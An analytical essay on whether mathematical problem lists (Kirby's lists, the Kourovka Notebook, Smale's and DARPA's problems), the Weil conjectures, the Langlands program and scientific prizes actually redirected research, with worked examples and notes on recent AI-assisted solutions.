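Low-dimensional topology is the study of knots, surfaces and other spaces of up to four dimensions. Kirby owed his own start to a problem list, according to Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology*. In 1963, as a graduate student in Chicago, he went to a conference in Seattle where John Milnor presented the seven problems he considered most important in topology. One was the annulus conjecture, about the shape of the region between two spheres. Kirby proved it in five or more dimensions in 1969, and his university promoted him directly to full professor and doubled his salary. He says that Milnor's list gave him a wider choice of projects than the people around him could have given him. This is good evidence that a list redirected one person's work, though somebody else would surely have worked on a conjecture that Milnor ranked so highly.

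Kirby began his own list thirteen years later, and it has had three versions.

| Published | How it came about | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Kirby started at a Stanford conference in 1976 and continued by phone, letter and conversation | About 80 problems |
| 1997 | He started again at a conference in Georgia in 1993 and collected problems by email | 415 problems |
| 2026 | A workshop in Pasadena in 2023 wrote the first half, and several hundred people contributed | Close to 400 problems |

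Kirby consulted widely for the first list but was "pretty much the final arbiter". The third list was a group effort. In their workshop report in *K3*, Baykur, Kirby and Ruberman describe how small groups discussed each proposal until they agreed on whether to include it and how to word it. A second participant then had to approve the text. About 230 problems were ready after five days. The discussions often changed the questions themselves, so participants did some of the framing before anyone outside had seen the list. The finished book, *K3* (2026), also has nearly a thousand subproblems and related questions.

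The three organisers write that the first two lists "stimulated and guided research", and that people who solve a Kirby problem usually point this out in their papers. In *The Importance of a Problem List* (2026), AIM, which hosted the workshop, says the third list is meant to set the field's direction for a decade or more. The organisers and AIM have an interest in thinking that such lists work. But other participants gave Quanta Magazine specific examples of how the lists reach young mathematicians. John Baldwin said that anyone writing a letter of recommendation for someone who has solved a Kirby problem mentions it. Arunima Ray's supervisor gave her the second list soon after she passed her qualifying exams in 2011, to show her "the big problems that people are interested in". The list could therefore influence a student's choice of topic, but by Ray's description she learned from it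 what topologists already cared about.

The first list also came out at a fortunate time. Low-dimensional topology was a small field in the early 1970s and grew enormously over the next decade. In 1981 Michael Freedman proved a four-dimensional version of the Poincaré conjecture, and a year later Thurston and Simon Donaldson brought in powerful methods from analysis and geometry. The list was nearly out of date within a few years. Research would have boomed without it, and the new methods probably changed the list more than it helped produce them.

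Most of the problems on the first two lists were still unsolved in 2023. Many had gone out of fashion, and the organisers carried over only a small share of the second list's open problems. A list can evidently have a great reputation in its field while researchers lose interest in many of its problems.

The third list has already helped with at least one problem. Topologists use certain algebras to tell knots apart, and Problem 5.16 is partly about whether an algorithm can determine when two of these algebras are equivalent. Robert Lipshitz, who had spoken at the workshop, suggested the problem to Manolescu and Rozenblyum, whose *Undecidability Problems for Semifree DG Algebras* gives a negative answer that a Google DeepMind system found. From any finite description of a group, one can build two algebras that are equivalent exactly when the group has only one element. No algorithm can recognise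 such groups from their descriptions, so none can determine when the algebras are equivalent. Manolescu and Rozenblyum call the solution "rather simple" in retrospect and think an expert in decidability might well have found it, but topologists had not. Writing a question down where people with other expertise can find it seems most useful in cases like this.

The list probably mattered much less for the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which David Gabai discussed in a lecture at the workshop. Topologists had wanted an answer for over forty years, regardless of any list. Freedman had shown that any four-dimensional space with the basic properties of a sphere can be continuously deformed into one. Under the smooth conjecture, the two must also match without creases or corners. 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a disproof on 4 December 2026.

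### The Kourovka Notebook

A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. In February 1965, at a Soviet symposium in Kourovka, a village near Sverdlovsk, Mikhail Kargapolov proposed compiling a collection of open problems about groups. A new issue has appeared every two to four years since. The 20th, from 2022, added 126 problems. In *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook*, the editors, Khukhro and Mazurov, count more than 500 contributors. They write that perhaps the most striking sign of its success is that mathematicians have solved more than three-quarters of the problems in the first issue.

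That is a much better record than Kirby's lists have, but it doesn't show that the Notebook had more influence. Its problems may be easier, and mathematicians have had longer to solve them. Many were also circulating before they appeared in the Notebook. The editors mark several of the early ones as a "well-known problem" and credit others to someone other than the submitter. *Some questions for possible submission to the next Kourovka notebook* states that most of its questions come from its author's own papers, going back to 1981.

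The Notebook's clearest advantage is that its editors maintain it. They move solved problems to an archive with references, correct faulty statements and remove the few problems that later work has made pointless. Group theorists have also published surveys of progress. *The group theory problems of the Kourovka Notebook* (Merzlyakov, 1982) covers the period between two of the symposia, and *Solved problems in the Kourovka Notebook* (Mazurov, 1991) covers the solutions. A group theorist in the 1980s could therefore find out fairly easily whether a question was still open. Readers of Erdős's papers had no such help until Bloom started his website.

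Even a well-maintained list did not guarantee that the right person would try each problem. Problem 16.11 of the Kourovka Notebook, from the 2006 issue, is about finite groups whose size is a power of a prime. Each such group has a commutator subgroup, which measures how far the order of multiplication matters. The problem asks whether this subgroup always has the same structure as the Frattini subgroup, another kind of subgroup, of some other group of this type. Ionin and Semidetnov (2026), in *On Some More Problems from the Kourovka Notebook*, used AI to find a counterexample with 256 elements. The main result they needed was a theorem from 1995, so the problem was already nearly solved when it entered the Notebook, but it remained open for twenty years.

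Several AI systems have now worked through parts of the Notebook. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (van Doorn, Judin and colleagues, 2026) presents solutions to eight problems by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. One problem dates from 1969. Another, by Stefan Kohl, is about multiplying n different elements of a group in every possible order. There are n! orders, but some may give the same product. Two elements, for example, give one product if the order doesn't matter and two if it does. Kohl asked whether, for every k from 1 to n!, some group and some choice of n elements give exactly k different products.

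The answer is yes. Aristotle's construction starts with a group in which every order gives a different product, and labels the products with codes that identify the order. Treating codes as equal when they agree modulo k leaves exactly k products. Kohl had already posted the question online in 2013, before it appeared in the Notebook, but the Notebook made it easy for people testing an AI system to find.

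AI has also helped choose the problems. After solving one problem from the Notebook, Ionin and Semidetnov asked their model to look for another that similar methods might solve. It surveyed many candidates, picked one from a later issue and constructed a counterexample. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a test of AI systems on research problems, includes several more Kourovka problems that AI solved in August and September. A mathematician can seldom read a thousand questions to find the few that suit a new technique. If a model can, long lists of modest problems may become more useful.

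### Smale's problems

In 1998 Smale published 18 problems for the next century, after Vladimir Arnold asked leading mathematicians for suggestions. He offered no prize. Smale had won the Fields Medal for proving the Poincaré conjecture in five or more dimensions, so he had the standing to attract attention.

The influence of Smale's list is hard to measure because it shares four problems with the Millennium list, and the Clay Institute's million-dollar prizes soon gave people a much more obvious reason to mention them. The Jacobian conjecture, another of Smale's problems, had been open since 1939. It says that if a certain determinant of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse. *Lipshitz-Sarkar refines mirrors more than Khovanov* (He, 2026) mentions that mathematicians using Anthropic's AI have found counterexamples in three or more variables. The conjecture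 was famous enough to attract these mathematicians without Smale's list.

Smale's seventeenth problem, on quickly finding approximate solutions to systems of polynomial equations, is more likely to show an effect of his list. It grew out of his research, and the specialists who later solved it referred to it by his number. The number was evidently well known in that small field, though they could also have found the question in his earlier papers.

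### DARPA's 23 challenges

DARPA funds research for the US military. In August 2007 one of its managers, Benjamin Mann, presented 23 mathematical challenges at the agency's conference (Modha 2007, *Dr. Benjamin Mann’s 23 Mathematical Challenges*). DARPA invited research proposals the following month (DARPA 2007) and again in 2008. According to *DARPA’s 23 mathematical questions*, the aim was "dramatically revolutionizing mathematics" and thereby strengthening the Defense Department. The forum post *DARPA Mathematical Challenges* (2008) records that the agency expected to make several awards but named no sum, since the amount would depend on the proposals and available funds.

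In principle, grants should redirect research more effectively than prizes, because they pay people before the work is done and even if it fails. But many of DARPA's challenges were extremely broad. The first was to develop a predictive mathematical model of the brain, and another was to "capture and harness stochasticity in nature" (Government Executive, *Contracting for Mathematical Genius*, 2008). In *Challenges for the Future* (2007), Corfield contrasted the challenges with Hilbert's preference for definite problems and compared them to his sixth problem, on the axioms of physics. The list also included the Riemann hypothesis, which is precise but was already well known.

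The easily documented response to DARPA's challenges consists mostly of announcements and blog posts. One of these, *Move over Hilbert, here comes DARPA* (2011), welcomed the challenges enthusiastically and suggested that they might take a century or two. The Association for Mathematical Research's catalogue includes Smale's list but not DARPA's. This does not show that the challenges had no effect. DARPA may have paid for valuable work whose authors never mentioned a challenge by number, and its records of proposals and awards would be much better evidence than the lack of publicity.

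### What might explain the difference

| | Kirby | Kourovka | Smale | DARPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problems | A leading topologist, later a large group | Hundreds of specialists | A Fields medallist | A funding agency |
| Main readers | One specialty | One specialty | All mathematicians | Researchers seeking grants |
| Upkeep | New versions after 19 and 29 years | A new issue every 2–4 years | Little | A second call after a year |
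| Precision | Mostly precise | Mixed | Mixed | Mostly vague |
| Money | None | None | None | Research grants |
| Evidence of influence | Users' and organisers' accounts | Editors' accounts and many solutions | Slight, apart from the seventeenth problem | Very slight |

Money and fame do not explain which lists guided a specialty. Of these list makers, only DARPA offered money, and Smale was far better known than Kargapolov. Hilbert had both fame and the mathematicians of Göttingen around him, so we can't tell from his success which mattered more.

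Having a community that meets frequently seems more important. Solving a Kirby problem helps a young topologist's career because the people who write and read recommendation letters know the list. Few readers would recognise a problem by its number on a list covering all of mathematics, unless the problem was already famous. Frequent meetings also helped the organisers of both specialist lists gather problems and learn of solutions.

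Updating a list probably matters less, since Kirby's first list kept its reputation through nearly twenty years without a new version. The editors of the third have considered the drawbacks of a continually updated online version. Baykur told Quanta Magazine that the older lists were informative partly because they showed how people thought about the field at the time. A list also doesn't have to explain how its problems fit into a larger theory. Contributors to Kirby's second list wrote detailed background for many entries, while most entries in the Kourovka Notebook are only a sentence or two long.

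The evidence on precision is mixed. Twenty problems from the Notebook's first issue remain in the main part of the 20th, and about half of them are open-ended requests to describe some class of groups or find conditions for something, so a successful list can contain many vague problems. Vague problems may be harder to finish, but confirming this would require knowing how many of the original problems were vague.

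Four lists are too few to test any of these explanations, particularly since two of the lists were included because specialists praise them. The features also tend to occur together, because people who know a subject well can state its questions precisely and already meet to discuss them.

A more serious difficulty is that a specialists' list may record an existing consensus. If hundreds of topologists choose the problems they find most interesting, they will probably work on many of them whether or not anyone publishes the list. The lists with the best testimony in their favour may therefore seem more influential than they were, because the people who wrote them later did the research.

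Even then, a list can help people who are not yet part of that consensus. A student whose department has no topologist can learn from Kirby's list what experts elsewhere consider important, and may choose a different problem because of it. The specialty as a whole might develop much as it would have without the list, but with more people able to contribute.

The proposals that the 2023 workshop rejected, like the unchosen problems on the Clay board's 1999 lists, could serve as a comparison group to help separate the two effects. Researchers would have to count human and AI solutions separately, because AI systems can now attempt many problems from a published list at once, while the rejected proposals are not in the book.

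## The Weil conjectures and the Langlands program

In 1947 André Weil quoted Hilbert on the importance of problems. Two years later he published several conjectures that were more closely connected than Hilbert's problems. Mathematicians can usually solve the entries on a list one at a time, and Dehn's solution of Hilbert's third problem didn't help anyone solve the seventh. Weil's conjectures all concerned the same objects, and he could soon describe the kind of theory that would prove them, although nobody had one yet. A connected set of conjectures like this is a research programme. The Langlands program, another famous example, began in January 1967, when Robert Langlands, a 30-year-old Canadian at Princeton, wrote Weil a letter.

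### Counting solutions in finite number systems

A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The simplest ones consist of the remainders after division by a prime. In the field of 5 elements, for example, 3 × 4 = 2, because 12 leaves remainder 2. The only squares in this field are 0, 1 and 4, so it is easy to find all the solutions of y² = x³ + 1:

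| x | x³ + 1 | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 or 4 |
| 1 | 2 | none |
| 2 | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 3 | none |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

That makes five solutions. Geometers add one point at infinity to every curve of this type, which brings the count to 6.

There is also a field of 25 elements. It consists of the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are remainders modulo 5. One could try all 25 values of x, but the first count already determines the answer. As Milne (2015), in *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields*, explains, every such curve has two numbers α and β that give its count Nₙ over the field of 5ⁿ elements:

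Nₙ = 1 + 5ⁿ − (αⁿ + βⁿ), with αβ = 5.

Since N₁ = 6, the sum α + β must be 0. Then α² + β² = (α + β)² − 2αβ = −10, and

N₂ = 1 + 25 + 10 = 36.

The same method gives 126 points over the field of 125 elements and 576 over the field of 625.

Here α and β are the two square roots of −5, so both have absolute value √5. For any elliptic curve over a field of q elements, the corresponding numbers have absolute value √q, so the count differs from q + 1 by at most 2√q. Over the field of 25 elements, the count differs from 26 by at most 10, so the largest possible count is 36.

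This bound is a form of the Riemann hypothesis. To see the connection, one packs all the counts into a single function, the zeta function of the curve:

Z(T) = exp(N₁T + N₂T²/2 + N₃T³/3 + …) = (1 + 5T²)/((1 − T)(1 − 5T)).

With T = 5^(−s), this function is zero only when the real part of s is ½, as Riemann conjectured for the nontrivial zeros of his zeta function.

### From curves to higher dimensions

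German mathematicians had worked out much of this by the mid-1930s. Emil Artin began it in his thesis but soon stopped. *Les conjectures de Weil* (Chambert-Loir, 2022) mentions a letter in which Artin complains of Hilbert's high-handed behaviour at a talk Artin gave in Göttingen and says he wants to drop the subject. Hilbert could evidently discourage work on a question as well as encourage it. In 1932 Artin told Hasse that his version of the Riemann hypothesis was connected with estimates that the English mathematician Harold Davenport was trying to improve. This persuaded Hasse to work on it, and he proved it for elliptic curves. Weil announced a proof for all curves in 1940, in a three-page note written in a French military prison. He later said that publishing it would have been premature in other circumstances.

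Weil's paper of 1949 is mostly a calculation of the number of solutions of one family of equations. Weil, in *Numbers of Solutions of Equations in Finite Fields*, says that it will contain "nothing new" except perhaps in the presentation. The conjectures come on the last two pages. They extend what he knew about curves to smooth sets of solutions of any dimension d over a field of q elements:

- Finitely many numbers like α and β determine the counts over all the larger fields.
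- These numbers have a symmetry. If α is one of them, so is q to the power d divided by α.
- Their absolute values can only be 1, √q, q, q√q and so on, up to q to the power d.
- The number of them with each absolute value is a Betti number of the corresponding shape over the complex numbers. Betti numbers count features such as separate pieces and independent loops.

The example shows how odd the last conjecture is. Over the complex numbers, the solutions of y² = x³ + 1, together with the point at infinity, form the surface of a doughnut. Its Betti numbers are 1, 2 and 1, for one piece, two independent loops and one closed surface. The formula for the counts contains one number of absolute value 1 (1 itself), two of absolute value √5 (α and β) and one of absolute value 5. Weil proposed that topology controls the number of solutions in arithmetic modulo 5, where there are no shapes to stretch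 or bend. His evidence was fairly thin. Pierre Dolbeault, a mathematician in Paris, had calculated the Betti numbers for him for one family of equations, and they matched his prediction.

### The theory Weil asked for

Weil did not mention cohomology in 1949. He explained his idea at the 1954 congress in Amsterdam, where von Neumann called it foolish to emulate Hilbert. The idea uses the Frobenius map, which raises every coordinate of a point to the power q. In the field of 5 elements, x⁵ = x for every x (2⁵ is 32, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5), and no other number in any larger field has this property. So a solution has its coordinates in the original field exactly when the Frobenius map leaves it unchanged, and counting these solutions means counting the map's fixed points.

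Topologists already had a formula for that. Solomon Lefschetz had shown how to count a map's fixed points from its effect on the cohomology groups of a space, whose dimensions are the Betti numbers. If H⁰, H¹, H² and so on are these groups and φ is the map, the number of fixed points is

N = Tr(φ on H⁰) − Tr(φ on H¹) + Tr(φ on H²) − …,

where the trace Tr is the sum of the map's eigenvalues. For the curve y² = x³ + 1 this gives 1 − (α + β) + 5 = 6. Someone who could construct such groups for shapes over finite fields would get the first conjecture from this formula, and the second from a known symmetry between the groups. Chambert-Loir writes that Weil's lecture set the direction of later work for good.

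It gave other mathematicians something they could build and test without first proving any of the conjectures. Jean-Pierre Serre found early that the groups could not be vector spaces over the rational numbers. Some elliptic curves, including y² = x³ + 1 over the field of 5 elements, have too many maps to themselves for those maps to act on a two-dimensional space over the rationals, as they would have to. Serre's objection does not apply to the ℓ-adic numbers, an extension of the rationals that depends on a prime ℓ, as long as ℓ differs from the prime on which the finite field is based. In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck and collaborators including Michael Artin (Emil's son) and Pierre Deligne built étale cohomology, which uses these numbers and has the properties Weil had asked for.

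In 1960 the American mathematician Bernard Dwork proved the first conjecture in every dimension without any cohomology. He wrote the zeta function as a ratio of two series that converge everywhere in a p-adic sense, and combined this with a crude upper bound on the number of solutions. The conjecture about absolute values, the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, was much harder. Grothendieck hoped to derive it from the standard conjectures, but these are still open. In 1974 Deligne published a proof that did not rely on them, using étale cohomology and a method that Robert Rankin had developed for modular forms.

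### The short proof of 2026

Mathematicians have since looked for easier proofs of Deligne's theorem, which are a partial test of whether Weil's theory was needed. The latest came out of Levent Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis. In a footnote to his November 2026 announcement, he sketched how one might prove the theorem with very simple estimates. According to 凤凰网's *数学界疯狂48小时！有限域黎曼猜想也被GPT-6 Astra攻克了* (2026), AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic turned the footnote into a proof within a day. The core of the proof is less than six pages long, while Deligne's two papers on the subject total more than 150. Zhang rewrote the proof for human readers in *On an elementary proof of Weil II* (2026).

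The proof begins with a device that all the earlier ones also use. Suppose α is one of the numbers in question and its absolute value should be at most B. Zhang multiplies together n copies of the space, so that αⁿ is one of the numbers for the product. A rather rough estimate then gives

|α|ⁿ ≤ Bⁿ q^(3/2), so |α| ≤ B q^(3/(2n)).

For q = 5, the extra factor is about 3.3 when n = 2 but only 1.02 when n = 100. It approaches 1 as n grows, so the absolute value of α cannot exceed B.

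The rough estimate needs little more than the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which undergraduates learn. But it bounds a sum in which large terms might cancel each other out. Zhang prevents this by choosing a surface inside the product for which only one of the relevant cohomology groups is nonzero. Zhang writes that étale cohomology "is still needed" for this step, and "elementary" describes only the estimates. *Weil conjectures and affine hypersurfaces* (2026), which had given another proof in January, also relies on étale cohomology.

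Mathematicians have spent half a century simplifying Deligne's proof, and they have removed most of his argument but not the theory that Weil asked for. This is fairly good evidence that the theory suited the problem, but weaker evidence that nothing else would have worked, because everyone who has looked for a new proof, and every AI model used to look for one, learned the subject in terms of étale cohomology. Deligne's general theorem is also a statement about étale cohomology, so one can hardly prove it without the theory. Weil's 1941 proof for curves, however, needed only geometry.

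### What Langlands proposed

The Langlands program relates Galois representations to automorphic representations (Frenkel, 2012, *Langlands Program, Trace Formulas, and Their Geometrization*), although the two seem to have little to do with each other. A Galois representation uses matrices to describe the symmetries among the roots of polynomial equations. Automorphic representations come from automorphic forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry, like the sine function's repetition every 2π but in more elaborate spaces. Each representation has a set of numbers for almost every prime. Langlands proposed that every Galois representation corresponds to an automorphic representation with the same numbers.

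The curve y² = x³ + 1 is an example here as well, because the number of points it has modulo each prime comes from a Galois representation. Its partner is the infinite product

t(1 − t⁶)⁴(1 − t¹²)⁴(1 − t¹⁸)⁴… = t − 4t⁷ + 2t¹³ + 8t¹⁹ − …,

which is a modular form, a type of automorphic form, if one sets t = e^(2πiz). For every prime p above 3, the number of points modulo p is p + 1 minus the coefficient of t to the power p. There is no t⁵ term, so the curve has 6 points modulo 5. The coefficient of t⁷ is −4, so it has 7 + 1 + 4 = 12 points modulo 7, which one can check by hand. The claim that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has a partner like this is the modularity conjecture, through which Wiles reached Fermat's Last Theorem.

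Langlands's conjectures cover much more than elliptic curves. Automorphic forms belong to groups of matrices, and Langlands attached to each such group a second group, now called its L-group. A suitable map from one L-group to another should carry automorphic forms from the first group of matrices to the second. When the first group is trivial, this principle gives the automorphic forms that correspond to Galois representations. When the matrices are single numbers, it reduces to the main theorem of class field theory, which Artin proved in the 1920s.

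### How the letter came about

Langlands was not working from a problem list. He spent the academic year 1965–66 looking for a version of class field theory for symmetries that do not commute, and for a way to attach functions similar to Riemann's zeta function to automorphic forms in general. Langlands (2015), in *Functoriality in the theory of automorphic forms*, recalls that he found nothing satisfactory. He had considered giving up mathematics and decided to move to Turkey for a while. Under less pressure and a little bored, he began some calculations with no particular goal, and they led him to the functions he had been looking for. The larger idea came to him in Princeton during the Christmas holidays of 1966.

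On 6 January 1967, Langlands and Weil both arrived early for a lecture and found the door locked. Langlands felt he had to say something, so he started to explain his idea. Weil suggested they talk about it another time, but Langlands wrote him a 17-page letter instead. In his covering note, Langlands (1967) said that he was certain of hardly any statement in the letter, and that if Weil did not want to read it as "pure speculation", he surely had a waste basket. When they talked later, Weil did not seem convinced. According to UBC SunSITE's *The work of Robert Langlands*, Weil never replied in writing, but he had the letter typed to make it easier to read, and copies circulated widely among specialists. Langlands first published the conjectures in 1970.

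Hilbert had some indirect influence on Langlands. As a student, Langlands bought a second-hand copy of Weyl's book on algebraic numbers and was delighted to learn that a famous old theorem about squares followed almost at once from a general theory, which Weyl had learned from Hilbert's *Zahlbericht*. As with Takagi, the influence came from Hilbert's theory of number fields rather than his list.

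### The program today

Most of what Langlands conjectured for the rational numbers is still open, but more is known about two easier settings. One replaces the rational numbers with functions on a curve over a finite field. Laurent Lafforgue proved the correspondence in this setting for the groups GLₙ of invertible n-by-n matrices. The other, the geometric Langlands correspondence, replaces automorphic forms with certain systems of differential equations. In *What is the Geometric Langlands Correspondence about?*, Ben-Zvi (2026) compares it to splitting white light into pure colours. Each system should decompose into basic ones, with the colours corresponding to the objects that play the role of Galois representations.

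In 2024 Dennis Gaitsgory, Sam Raskin and seven colleagues proved the main form of the geometric conjecture, in a series ending with *Proof of the geometric Langlands conjecture V* (2024). The proof is thousands of pages long and has, in Ben-Zvi's words, "relatively few easily stated immediate consequences". *Geometric Langlands in positive characteristic from characteristic zero* (Gaitsgory and Raskin, 2025) extends part of the result to the kind of curves Weil studied. The extension is complete for GLₙ, but for other groups Gaitsgory and Raskin say they have not solved "the most mysterious part", showing that every basic object on the Galois side has a partner.

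Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math's Mysterious Langlands Program Really About?* (2026) reports that hundreds of mathematicians have worked on the program over several decades, and that most other mathematicians don't quite know what to make of it. The program seems to have held a specialty together for half a century while remaining nearly unreadable to everyone else. Hilbert, by contrast, wanted problems that you could explain to the first person you met in the street.

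### Would these theories exist anyway?

Milne writes that Weil's conjectures "drove much of the progress in algebraic and arithmetic geometry" in the decades that followed. One argument for this is that few people would have wanted a cohomology theory for finite fields without the conjectures. It is hard to see why anyone would look for the topology of a shape with finitely many points unless they had reason to think it would help count them. Étale cohomology also closely fits what Weil asked for, but this is weaker evidence, because ordinary cohomology has the same properties and any geometer trying to imitate it would have aimed for them.

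While Weil's paper was in press, Hua Luogeng and Harry Vandiver published what he called substantially the same formula for the number of solutions, so the calculation would have appeared in 1949 even without him. Weil credits them only with the formula, and the connection with Betti numbers seems to have been his alone. By 1951 Jean Delsarte, who had founded Bourbaki with Weil and others, had given a talk on the subject in the group's seminar. The published text, *Nombre de solutions des équations polynomiales sur un corps fini* (Delsarte 1952), cites Weil's paper.

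However, Weil was extending a line of work that Artin, Hasse and others had followed for almost thirty years. Once he had proved the Riemann hypothesis for curves, somebody would surely have asked about surfaces. Dwork also made progress on the conjectures with quite different tools. Without Weil, the questions about counting solutions over finite fields would probably have come up within a decade or so, but perhaps without the link to topology, and Grothendieck might then have built something else.

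Much of Langlands's material was also available by 1966. Among the results he combined, he names work by Artin, Tsuneo Tamagawa, Harish-Chandra and Ichiro Satake. Japanese mathematicians had already proposed at least one important case, the modularity conjecture, which Langlands had not heard of when he wrote the letter. Physicists later arrived independently at a duality between electric and magnetic forces that, Ben-Zvi says, turned out to be another view of the same structure. Mathematicians would therefore probably have found many of the correspondences eventually, one by one, without Langlands. They might have taken much longer to see them as parts of a single pattern, since even Weil, who knew the modularity conjecture well, was not persuaded when Langlands showed him the pattern.

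There is better evidence that the Weil conjectures and the Langlands program framed later research than that most problem lists redirected it. The evidence for redirection is mostly people's recollections, whereas one can compare Weil's 1954 lecture directly with what Grothendieck's group built in the 1960s, and specialists still use the L-groups that Langlands introduced in his letter. This evidence doesn't show how many years the conjectures saved.

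The Weil conjectures and the Langlands program are also two of the most successful programmes in modern mathematics, and nobody has made a list of the failures. Grothendieck's standard conjectures might belong on such a list. In them, too, the person best placed to know described the kind of theory that would prove the last of Weil's conjectures. Deligne proved it without them, and they remain unproved more than fifty years later.

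## Statistical studies of prizes and priority lists

Nobody can run an experiment on the effect of past problem lists, but someone about to publish a new one could. They would collect, say, 200 problems that all deserve a place, toss a coin for each, publish the ones that came up heads and withhold the rest. Twenty years later they would count the work done on each group. Some problems would be more ready to be solved than others, but the coin tosses would divide these about evenly between the groups, so a large difference in the work done would be due to the list.

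List-makers have good reasons not to choose among candidate problems at random. They want to publish their best problems, a contributor whose favourite was left out by chance would probably complain, and the experiment would take decades to produce a result. Researchers therefore mostly have to study lists and prizes that other people have already chosen, and their methods differ in how well they make up for the lack of random selection.

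### Three ways to compare

A before-and-after count is the weakest method, and the figures in *The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics* (Schlenker, 2020) show why. Schlenker sorted 247,677 articles from about 140 leading journals by subject, and his periods happen to fall on either side of the Clay Institute's announcement in May 2000.

| Subject | Clay problems in it | Share of articles 1984–88 | 1997–2000 | 2013–16 |
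|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial differential equations | Navier–Stokes | 10.2% | 11.5% | 17.6% |
| Algebraic geometry and number theory | Riemann, Hodge, Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer | 9.5% | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| Topology | Poincaré | 6.0% | 4.6% | 3.8% |

The increase in the first row does not show that a million-dollar prize transformed the study of differential equations. Algebraic geometry and number theory had three of the seven prizes, yet their share fell slightly. Most papers on differential equations also have nothing to do with whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. Whole subjects are far too broad to measure the prizes' effect, and even a count for each problem would not show what would have happened without the prizes.

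A matched comparison pairs each listed topic with unlisted ones that looked similar beforehand, and checks how they differ afterwards. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in the unlisted topics from the change in the listed ones:

effect = (listed after − listed before) − (unlisted after − unlisted before).

This allows one group to be larger than the other at the start, but it assumes that both would have grown equally without the list. Researchers can make that assumption more believable by first matching the topics on past growth. Even then, they can't correct for something that only the people who chose the topics knew.

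### Prizes and the growth of topics

Jin and colleagues combined matching with difference-in-differences. They used Wikipedia to identify 405 scientific prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and counted a topic as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it. They found good matches for 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines. Each had five matches from the same discipline, chosen so that the two groups had developed in the same way on six measures in each of the ten years before the prize. After the prize, the prizewinning topics exceeded their matches on all six measures.

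| Measure | Lead of prizewinning topics after ten years |
|---|---|
| Papers per year | 40% |
| Citations per year | 33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% |
| Scientists who continue to work on the topic | 55% |
| Newcomers to the topic | 37% |
| Star scientists (the most cited 5% of the discipline) | 47% |

Their regression results also show how misleading a simple before-and-after count would have been. In the decade after the prize, the yearly number of papers on the matched topics averaged about e^0.609 ≈ 1.84 times its earlier level, although these topics had won nothing. In the prizewinning topics it averaged e^(0.609 + 0.213) ≈ 2.28 times the earlier level. A before-and-after count would therefore credit the prizes with more than doubling the output. The difference-in-differences estimate is

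2.28/1.84 ≈ 1.24,

or 24% more papers, averaged over the decade. (The 40% in the table is the lead in the tenth year, when it was largest.)

These averages are a poor guide to any single topic. Only 60% of the prizewinning topics grew faster than their own matches, and about half would be expected to do so by chance. If the same were true of problem lists, a historian who examined a few listed problems could easily miss a real effect or see one that was not there.

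Research funding does not seem to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues examined 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Before the prize, these topics had no more funding than their matches, and their funding stayed flat afterwards. Other funders may have behaved differently. Prizes that came with money were followed by slightly more growth than those without, but whether the prize was for recent work mattered much more.

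### Why prizes are an imperfect guide to lists

Nearly all of these prizes reward work already done, so newcomers to a prizewinning topic can start from a successful result and often a method, whereas the reader of a problem list gets only a question. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman pointed out that a prize might even drive people away by suggesting that the best work on a topic is finished, a concern that hardly applies to an open problem. This cannot be the usual effect of prizes, because Jin and colleagues found more growth on average in prizewinning topics.

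The matching also doesn't account for what juries know beyond past counts. Jury members hear about unpublished results and know which subjects the best students are choosing. If they prefer topics that are about to grow quickly, those topics will outgrow their matches even if nobody notices the prize. The timing gives this explanation some support. The extra growth begins in the year after the award, and few scientists can change topic, finish new research and publish it that quickly, so at least some of the early growth probably came from work already under way. But the lead continued to widen for a decade, and the jury's foresight is unlikely to explain all of it.

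The larger growth after prizes for recent work fits both explanations. Brian Uzzi, one of the paper's three authors, told Physics World, in *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, that such a prize gives people a sense that a boom is coming. But a jury that rewards recent work is also more likely to choose a topic that is already growing. The paper calls its test "non-causal", but Uzzi was less cautious in the interview. He said the team had found no evidence that money drives science and added that "it is a prize that has that effect".

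The link between prizes and topics is also loose. With 2,900 awards and more than 11,000 topics, each award is linked to about four topics on average, and the jury can't have had all of them in mind. This probably makes the estimates too low, because they average in topics that the prize did little to publicize. Another problem pushes the estimates up. The matched topics come from the same discipline, so a scientist who leaves one of them for a prizewinning topic is counted twice, as a gain for one and a loss for the other. Slightly more than half of the newcomers had published on something else before. Jin and colleagues found no unusual growth in the matched topics after the prize, but we can't infer from this how many papers the discipline as a whole gained.

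Challenge prizes, which set a task in advance and pay whoever completes it, are closer to a list such as the Clay Institute's. The evidence on them is thin, and even Challenge Works, which has an interest in such prizes, calls it "emergent" in its *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026). That publication reports wide agreement that challenge prizes complement other ways of supporting innovation rather than replace them, and that a badly designed prize can do harm.

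### A priority list ten years on

In 2008, a workshop of conservation researchers and practitioners discussed and voted on candidate questions to choose the 100 whose answers would do most to protect the world's biodiversity. Jucker, Wintle and colleagues followed up on these questions a decade later in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*.

Jucker and colleagues measured each question's relevance with a survey. The 222 respondents each scored ten randomly chosen questions from 1 to 10 for relevance and for their own familiarity with the topic. To measure effort, the team counted review papers published since 2009, reasoning that a topic needs a fair amount of research before anyone can review it. Their searches produced 23,611 reviews. They read the titles and abstracts of 6,934, judged 2,142 pertinent, and estimated an average of 53 pertinent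 reviews per question.

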